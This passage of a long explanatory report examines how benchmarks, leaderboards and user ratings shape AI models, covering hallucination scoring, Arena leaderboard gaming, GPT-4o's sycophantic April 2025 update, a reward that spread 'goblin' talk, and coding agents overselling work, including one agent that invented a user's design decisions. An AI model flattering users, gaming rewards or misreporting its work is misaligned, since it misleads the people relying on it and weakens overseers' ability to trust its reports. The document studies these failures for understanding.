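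OpenAI's results are less consistent. GPT-5 had a rate of 81 percent in the first results. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers but answered wrongly more often and admitted ignorance less. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 92 percent at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis did not record a large improvement until September 2026, a year after OpenAI's own researchers had published their diagnosis, when GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the new model was not simply declining more questions across the board. The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate has gone back up, because it comes from the revised test, which leaves out many easy questions.

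By then OpenAI was presenting the model with its own figure for the hallucination rate. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the first version of the launch post gave the rate as 4.2 percent and that the company later changed the figure. Artificial Analysis measured 51 percent for the same model, so the two rates almost certainly measure different things.

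This timing fits the idea that developers respond to penalties but does not establish that they do. Artificial Analysis gives no cause for Astra's improvement, and many changes to training could have produced it. gpt-5-thinking-mini was also declining half of SimpleQA's questions before AA-Omniscience existed. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same budget, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often they guess on unfamiliar questions.

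Most of the index is still not scored the way Kalai and colleagues advise. According to Artificial Analysis, several of the index's other tests, such as Terminal-Bench, still score each attempt as pass or fail. Outside the index, the firm runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit for work containing a serious hallucination. Its separate Decision Index includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer.

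### Other causes of guessing

Grading cannot be the whole explanation, because models hallucinate before anyone grades their answers. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Many facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out those it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Other errors come from false statements in the training data or from tasks that a model handles badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

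The 2025 paper accepts all this and argues only that grading explains why hallucinations survive later training. Its best evidence that later training matters is an older result from GPT-4. After pretraining, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well. This result shows that later training can make a model overconfident, but not that accuracy benchmarks were the reason. Users may also prefer definite answers, in which case training on their ratings would reward guessing regardless of how benchmarks are graded.

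A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. It does not prevent wrong answers that are well supported by the information available to the model.

### How penalties go wrong

Developers can game a penalty for wrong answers by making a model abstain too often. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 on AA-Omniscience and come fourth out of 36 in the first results, though the real model that abstained most still attempted 42 percent of the questions. They suggest halving the penalty, which would make constant refusal less competitive but would also lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50 to 33 percent.

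The hallucination rate is easier to game than the net score because it gives no credit for knowledge. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate, as the Intelligence Index does, can also lower a model's score when it learns a right answer. A model with roughly Fable 5.2's results gets 79 of every 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its accuracy adds 7.9 points to its index score and its hallucination rate of 12/21 adds 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If the model learns the answer to one of the questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises to 80 percent, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12/20, and the total falls to 10.00. A developer optimising for the index would therefore gain nothing by teaching the model that fact. The net score avoids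 this problem because every additional right answer raises it.

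## Public rankings, launch announcements and the research they steer

Many requests to a chatbot, such as to make an email friendlier, have no right answer that a program can check. Chatbot Arena ranks models on such requests by asking people which answer they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Developers and journalists came to treat its ranking as the standard comparison of chat models.

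### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each model a strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

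π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. If A wins two-thirds of its contests with B, and B wins two-thirds of its contests with C, then A's estimated chance of beating C is 80 percent, even if the two have never been compared. Arena converts the strengths to points, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of contests.

These inferences need a fair sample of votes and a steady mix of requests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found problems with both. Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while the share of requests in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a similar change in requests changed the ranking. But the paper's main criticism was of what companies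 could do before releasing a model.

### Llama 4 and its private versions

In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in Arena's ranking. Users were puzzled because it seemed to them no better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. They also published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the ranking and promised to update their rules.

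Singh and colleagues collected data on about 2 million contests and found that Meta privately tested 27 versions in one month before the release. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10 private versions on the main ranking in early 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A company could see each version's score and publish only the one it preferred, which tends to overstate the winner's ability, as in the best-of-25 example.

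LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any developer may test as many versions as the system has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. LMArena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company that can enter dozens of versions and keep the winner has a strong incentive to do so.

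The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, picking the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points, enough to win 57 percent of contests against an average version. An earlier edition of their paper gave a larger figure. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique from Arena's side, points out that the simulation behind that figure did not use the Bradley–Terry model. In LMArena's simulation, 50 tests raised the score by only about 11 points, and the gain disappeared as new votes came in.

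Much of this difference comes from the assumptions. LMArena simulated identical versions, so the winner's lead was entirely luck and would disappear with new votes. Singh and colleagues simulated versions of different strength, so part of the winner's lead would last. LMArena replies that a lasting lead reflects a better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. But the votes measure only which version Arena's visitors prefer. A version tuned to please those visitors can keep its score however many new votes are cast and still disappoint people who use it for something else.

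Singh's team also entered two identical copies of a small model on the real Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that keeps only the higher score still gains four places.

LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the model was tuned to please voters. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on LMArena, so both sides have a stake in the rules.

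### Practice on Arena's data

Each contest also sends the developer a real user's request, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 30 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Such data is useful because the requests repeat. About 7 percent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh's team fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same budget, varying only the share of Arena data. They compared the copies with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

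| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With the budget fixed, the win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The fall was larger with 30 percent Arena data than with 70 percent, so it may be noise. In the effort model, k looks close to zero here, because training on Arena data did little harm to general knowledge but did not improve it. MMLU is a limited check, however, since a short round of fine-tuning seldom adds much knowledge.

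LMArena objects that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so a gain on it is not a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6 percent correlation between the two rankings. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and it could weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena's requests. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit on Arena from such training plausible, but does not measure it.

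Voters can also reward wrong answers. Surge AI, a data supplier with a commercial interest in the subject, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blames voters' liking for bold text, lists and emojis.

In 2024, Arena's operators began adjusting scores for style. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimates how much each feature affects votes and removes that effect from the scores. Models therefore gain less from padding their answers. The adjustment cannot correct for features that nobody has measured, such as flattery, and it may penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more information.

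### What companies show at launch

A company announcing a model chooses which results to show. Suppose two equally good models are given 20 tests and their scores differ only by chance. Each will lead on about ten, so both companies can truthfully publish a chart in which their own model wins every test shown.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. There were 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63 percent) were highlighted by only one developer and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two new models will therefore often find few results in common.

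Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 54 percent of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents. xAI, the developer of Grok, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, one of the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, contains only chemistry, physics and biology questions. It was designed to help researchers study how people can supervise AI on questions too hard for them to check.

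Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety or bias. Companies usually report safety and bias results in model cards, which are longer technical documents. The study left these out, so it shows what companies advertise rather than what they test.

Known faults did not seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 percent of the benchmark's mentions in launch announcements came after that report. The benchmark was new and its use was growing anyway, so the criticism may have slowed its spread but did not stop it.

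Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. They studied only public announcements, so they are inferring the companies' motives. The choice of benchmarks also varies for reasons other than marketing. Models that produce images or sound need their own tests, and new abilities such as using software tools need new ones.

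The finding partly weakens the critics' case. A company that can choose tests that suit its model has less need to train the model for a particular one. Buyers get a flattering picture either way, but picking results after training does not make the model worse. The pressure to train for a test should be strongest for tests a company cannot easily leave out, such as the few benchmarks that most rivals report.

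### Do buyers and investors respond?

The care companies take over their announcements suggests they expect people to read the scores, but the evidence that scores change what buyers and investors do is mostly indirect. Arena began selling detailed performance analyses to developers and other businesses in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

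These figures show that businesses will pay to know how models compare, but not that a higher rank wins customers. Arena's investors were also betting on demand for evaluation, whichever model ranks first. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standardised test scores and want to know which model suits their own business. If so, general rankings may be losing some influence over the customers with the most to spend. Researchers could test that influence by comparing developers' sales after they narrowly gain or miss first place, since a lead of a few points is largely luck.

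### Ideas that score badly at first

Scores also affect which research people pursue. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that a field with one dominant way of judging work gives too little support to ideas whose value appears only later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, such as the bones in the jaws of early mammals that became part of the middle ear. People can find a second use for an idea only if somebody preserves it in the meantime, and they call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax".

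They object to judging research by scores, whichever benchmark supplies them, so the variety that Baack and colleagues found does not refute their objection. A new method usually has to match the scores of established ones to attract attention. Established methods have had years of tuning, and their users share software and hardware suited to those methods. Researchers have to recreate much of this for a new method before it can compete.

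Lotfi and colleagues use neural networks, the basis of today's AI, as their main historical case. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a rival method, appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and many researchers switched to them. Neural networks overtook them once researchers had more data, better training methods and graphics chips that could do the calculations quickly. Lotfi and colleagues call the switch to support vector machines "locally rational but ultimately misleading".

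The case can also support relying on benchmarks. Without the data and chips, neural networks may have been the worse choice for most purposes, in which case the scores were accurate. A neural network's success on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 then helped persuade much of the field to change course. Relying on scores delayed this change, though nobody can determine by how long.

Their other detailed case is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks. In this method, one network produces images or other data while a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. "Generative Adversarial Nets" claimed only that the framework had potential, not that its images were better than those from existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became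 one of the most cited works in machine learning. The case shows that a results-minded reviewer can undervalue an idea, but it is at most an example of a good paper that was nearly rejected.

Both ideas are well known because they eventually succeeded, so Lotfi and colleagues also look for signs that research as a whole is narrowing. They cite a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues of about 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stagnated and that work involving private companies was less varied but more influential than academic work. They also cite a 2026 analysis of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools increase individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of subjects that scientists collectively study.

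The 2026 analysis covers the use of AI in science and contains little about benchmarks. The 2020 study is more relevant, but it predates the chatbot boom and does not isolate the cause of the narrowing. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the cost of computing, the growing role of industry and agreement on methods that work all contribute. They claim only that benchmarks plausibly contribute too, because competing on scores favours whoever has the most computing power.

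### Whether safety scores track safety

Lotfi and colleagues expect the harm to be greater in safety research. People disagree about what it means for an AI system to be safe, or aligned with human values, and have to settle the criteria by discussion, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Decades of capabilities research have also given people reason to believe that higher scores go with better systems. Lotfi and colleagues say that no such link has yet been established for measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. If developers start competing on one of these measures too early, the field may settle on it before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing.

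Arena released a new alignment ranking with its October funding. According to IT之家, the ranking measures whether models take actions the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Whether a model finished a task is a matter of fact, so the boundary between capability and safety is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Their warning applies when a ranking based on three kinds of behaviour becomes a ranking of "alignment". A company could rise in that ranking by correcting those three and neglecting others. Arena also earns part of its income from the developers it ranks, although it describes itself as a neutral third party.

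### Past success and unseen losses

Lotfi and colleagues accept that research driven by benchmarks has been extraordinarily successful, producing GPT-4 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, but they say that benchmarks could only select from ideas that already existed. Neural networks were available because a few researchers had kept working on them through two slumps in AI funding. Lotfi and colleagues also argue that success with capabilities does not predict success with safety, where the goal itself is in dispute.

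The reply explains why exploration matters, but it also shows that some exploration survived. Lotfi and colleagues date the benchmark era from 1987, and neural networks survived the years within it when support vector machines dominated. Their argument therefore requires conditions to be harsher today than in the 1990s. This is plausible because computing now costs too much for a small group to train a model that competes with the best.

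Another objection is that nobody can observe lost ideas, so no evidence could prove the claim wrong. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot identify the losses. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. The comparison is imperfect because a neglected paper, unlike an extinct species, can be recovered. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, years before its main use. Skills and research groups are harder to revive, though, and losing them may be more serious.

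They also point out that if they are wrong, supporting unfashionable work wastes some effort, but if they are right, the field is making a worse mistake by discarding what it most needs. This justifies spending something on such work, but not any particular amount. They propose that conferences judge papers under several separate standards, so that a new idea can be accepted without a record score, and that funders support exploratory projects for a limited time.

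Such schemes could also make the claim easier to test. Some funders already use lotteries to choose among grant proposals of similar quality. If a funder picked some AI projects by lottery and others by their expected benchmark results, researchers could compare how much each group's ideas mattered later. Judging by the history of neural networks, an answer might take 10 or 20 years.

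## What buyers and users reward

A developer that trains for tests still has to sell its product. Customers who use a model every day notice when it fails, and if enough of them leave, the developer will lose more revenue than a misleading benchmark score brought in. The market may therefore counteract some of the pressures described so far. But customers also reward answers that please them and results they can check easily, so their choices may introduce another bias.

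How much effort a developer puts into work the tests leave out depends on how often customers notice failures. In the effort model described earlier, *w* is the strength of the developer's own reason to do that work, such as the fear of losing customers. Suppose *w* equals the share of failures that customers notice, *k* is 0.5 and the reward for test scores is 1. The developer then puts 0.67 units of effort into the untested work if customers notice every failure, and none if they notice only half.

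In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that incentives currently favour gaming benchmarks. He writes that an AI company's valuation rises when it reports good scores and does not fall when academics question them. Ordinary software companies don't bypass their own tests, because they need those tests to deliver good products. His point about valuations concerns investors, but customers have more direct experience of the product.

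### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Customers' approval can also mislead a developer, as it did in April 2025 when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, a term *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses for models that seek human approval in unwanted ways. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators to appear better without improving. In that sense, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking with people as the graders.

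OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

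The company then ran its usual checks on the model. Its automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the testers' impressions were its only grounds for holding back the update. It released the model because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

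The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. So a favourable result was likely whether or not the model had become more useful.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

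OpenAI corrected the sycophantic model within a week of releasing it, partly in response to users, as defenders of the market would predict. But users had also helped to cause the problem. A rating records how someone feels about one answer, and OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People could enjoy individual replies and still object to the model once they had seen more of it. The change was also large enough to notice quickly. A smaller increase in flattery might have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints.

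OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even minor updates. Users still complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. That is a milder fault than encouraging someone's anger, and the complaints do not show how often later models flatter people.

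### How a reward for nerdiness spread

OpenAI's first account also promised users a choice of several personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another problem, which one of these personalities, "Nerdy", later caused. While investigating the complaints about GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, mostly as a metaphor.

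ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of its responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other styles. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for playful, nerdy language. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to receive higher scores under this reward in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

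The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reuses some of a model's answers as examples in later training. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress it.

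Nobody intended to reward goblins, and no test score fell because of them. Users and employees noticed them, which supports the market argument, but OpenAI took months to find the cause of a habit that a simple word count can detect. A slight tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

### What a heart measures

OpenAI has not published how much its use of ratings changed GPT-4o, but Meta has released figures for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted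 hearts, and tested each on at least a million real requests.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. This is causal Goodhart, because a good conversation leads to both a farewell and a heart, but adding a farewell doesn't improve the conversation. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on its scores would do little to discourage errors.

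Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent increase is only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The fall in helpfulness is more informative. Because the three versions had otherwise identical training, the experiment is close to the one needed to find the sign of k, and here pleasing users conflicted with helping them. However, the helpfulness score is itself a proxy, produced by a model trained on the judgments of paid annotators, whose priorities may differ from users'.

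Another Meta team decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one later to the final answer. They also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team therefore used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose training examples. Developers can thus learn from users' behaviour without directly rewarding the model for ratings, but only if they know how the ratings mislead.

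### What users of coding agents receive

Coding agents often give programmers too favourable a picture of their work, even though programmers should be harder to fool than people looking for company, because they can run the code. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. It defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol argued the other side in every case Opus classed as severe.

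Agents oversold their work in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, though severe cases were rare. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them in a file of the user's decisions. The user found out only when they saw the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

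In Transluce's own sessions the rate was 5.7 percent, with 0.1 percent severe, or about a sixth of the overall SWE-chat rate. The two groups may have differed in tasks, models and instructions, so the gap doesn't show that expert users get more honest agents. The SWE-chat rate also includes misleading claims that the agent later corrected. Most of those sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

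Checking everything an agent does would defeat the purpose of using one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who leave those decisions to the agent will often rely on its summary or a quick test, but code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable, as the maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench solutions found.

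If developers train an agent on whether users accept its work, overselling that work will earn a reward whenever the user doesn't check it. Transluce's study shows that overselling is common, but not whether such training causes it.

### How companies choose a model

Companies have more reason than individuals to compare models carefully, since they spend more. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a survey of 100 executives at large companies. All three writers work for a16z, an investment firm that owns a stake in OpenAI. They found that 81 percent of the companies were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Anthropic's models were used regularly by 44 percent of the companies, and about 19 percent more were only testing them.

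OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, which many companies had adopted early. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives pointed to its rapid gains in ability. These answers suggest that buyers look at performance on particular jobs more than at an overall ranking. But 65 percent preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, because they trusted them and found their products easier to buy and connect to existing systems. Some kept older OpenAI models that "work well enough". This inertia limits what a company can gain from first place on a benchmark and protects suppliers whose models have fallen behind.

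The executives were not a random sample, and they were describing their own behaviour. The survey gives no figures for how often companies run their own tests or how much benchmark rank affects their choice. In a 2025 commentary for Fortune, the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, argued that popular benchmarks distract buyers and developers, and that companies should test models in the conditions where they will use them. The journalist Aaron Holmes reports in *Enterprises Take Model Evaluation Into Their Own Hands* that some companies have begun to do this, though buyers often need help working out which model suits a task.

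*State of AI* (2026) analyses which models customers use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, and some expensive models were among the most popular. The study takes this as a sign that customers care more about quality and reliability than about price. But better models usually cost more, so a comparison across models can't show how customers would respond if one model's price changed. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also points out that a few models and applications dominate the platform. A handful of large customers can therefore shape the figures. The data also don't separate a model's quality from its reputation, which benchmark scores help to create.

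### Customers who can check and customers who cannot

A company that uses a model to process invoices can compare the results with the correct totals. If it switches suppliers when the error rate is too high, it rewards competence at that task, regardless of the model's scores on public benchmarks. Checking the design of a large program takes much more work, so a company may settle for passing tests and a confident report, which rewards the agents that are best at producing them.

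Consumers often have less evidence for judging an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job cannot compare the answer with a correct one, and may not know for years whether the advice was good. In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that training on people's preferences can penalise a model for being accurate when the facts contradict what the user believes. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user thinks. If so, sycophancy will get worse as models become more capable, unless developers correct for it.

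Consumer demand can also lead developers to sacrifice benchmark performance. When Nie and colleagues' character model was ready to launch, it scored 50.5 percent on a mathematics test and 66.6 percent on a programming test, compared with 68.0 and 86.0 percent for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. Meta accepted the lower scores because it was selecting for engagement, meaning how many people chat with the characters and how much. Commercial pressure therefore does not always favour test-taking, but this case gives little reason to expect the market to select for understanding.

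The distinction between businesses and consumers is approximate. A home cook can tell whether a recipe worked, while a law firm may not discover a mistake in a contract until there is a dispute. Within a company, the manager who chooses a model may never use it, so the failures staff notice may not affect what the company buys.

### Private tests inside the labs

Developers have a commercial reason to learn what their models are really like before customers do. OpenAI's list of pre-release checks includes private question sets, long conversations with expert testers, safety tests and trials with real users. Nie and colleagues keep their test conversations separate from their training conversations. They tried each of the eight updates released to the public on randomly chosen users for a week, and seven increased engagement.

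Version 12, the exception, shows how a trial can expose a false score. The team had trained reward models to predict which replies people find most engaging, and it also used them as graders. On conversations from real users, one grader scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in the trial with real users, the amount of chatting per active user fell by 2.9 percent. A second grader, trained on conversations from inside the company, had scored the new version higher only 43.7 percent of the time. The team concluded that it had trained too hard to raise its reward model's score, and now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. The later versions raised engagement again.

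This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, with real users in place of the gold model. A company that can run such trials has a check that no public benchmark provides. But the trial measures what the company wants, and a week is too short to show whether a model gives good advice or makes people dependent on it. OpenAI released the sycophantic model partly because of its trial results.

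Outsiders learn about these tests only when a company chooses to describe them. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts across ten models, but removed the numbers from the accompanying chart. Nie and colleagues give changes in engagement as percentages without the totals, and reported that version 12 had failed roughly a year or more after it happened. OpenAI explained its tests in detail only after a public failure. It described the results for the April 2025 update as good but did not publish them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a closer look would have revealed the problem.

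## Capability thresholds and proposed limits

Under a safety framework, a high score on a private test of dangerous abilities can oblige a developer to add costly safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. This gives the developer a reason to find out what its models can do, but also a reason to prefer a low score.

### From a named danger to a release decision

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, a company with a safety framework names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. It also sets out how and when it will test for them and how the results will affect training and release. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, calls such promises "if-then commitments", in which the company agrees to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a capability threshold. At a summit in Seoul in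 2024, 16 companies signed similar safety commitments.

For biological weapons, for example, the named danger might be a model that enables people with only basic technical training to make and use one. To test for this, the developer can ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If the model raises the success rate enough, it has reached the threshold and the precautions apply. The developer has to judge how large an increase is enough, and it also wants to sell the model.

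The three best-known frameworks divide the dangers differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 the company added one for manipulating people's beliefs on a large scale. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a written case that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons from models that could help them make new ones.

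State laws have begun to make these promises legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write all three states' rules into federal law.

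California and New York both let the developer decide which level of ability is too dangerous. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer can no longer drop a promise without anyone noticing. But the framework binds a company only to what it promises, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

### What a threshold rewards

A threshold makes a developer measure something it might otherwise ignore, which can improve measurement generally. For its framework evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The method, described in the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. This reduces the influence of any single benchmark that a developer has trained for.

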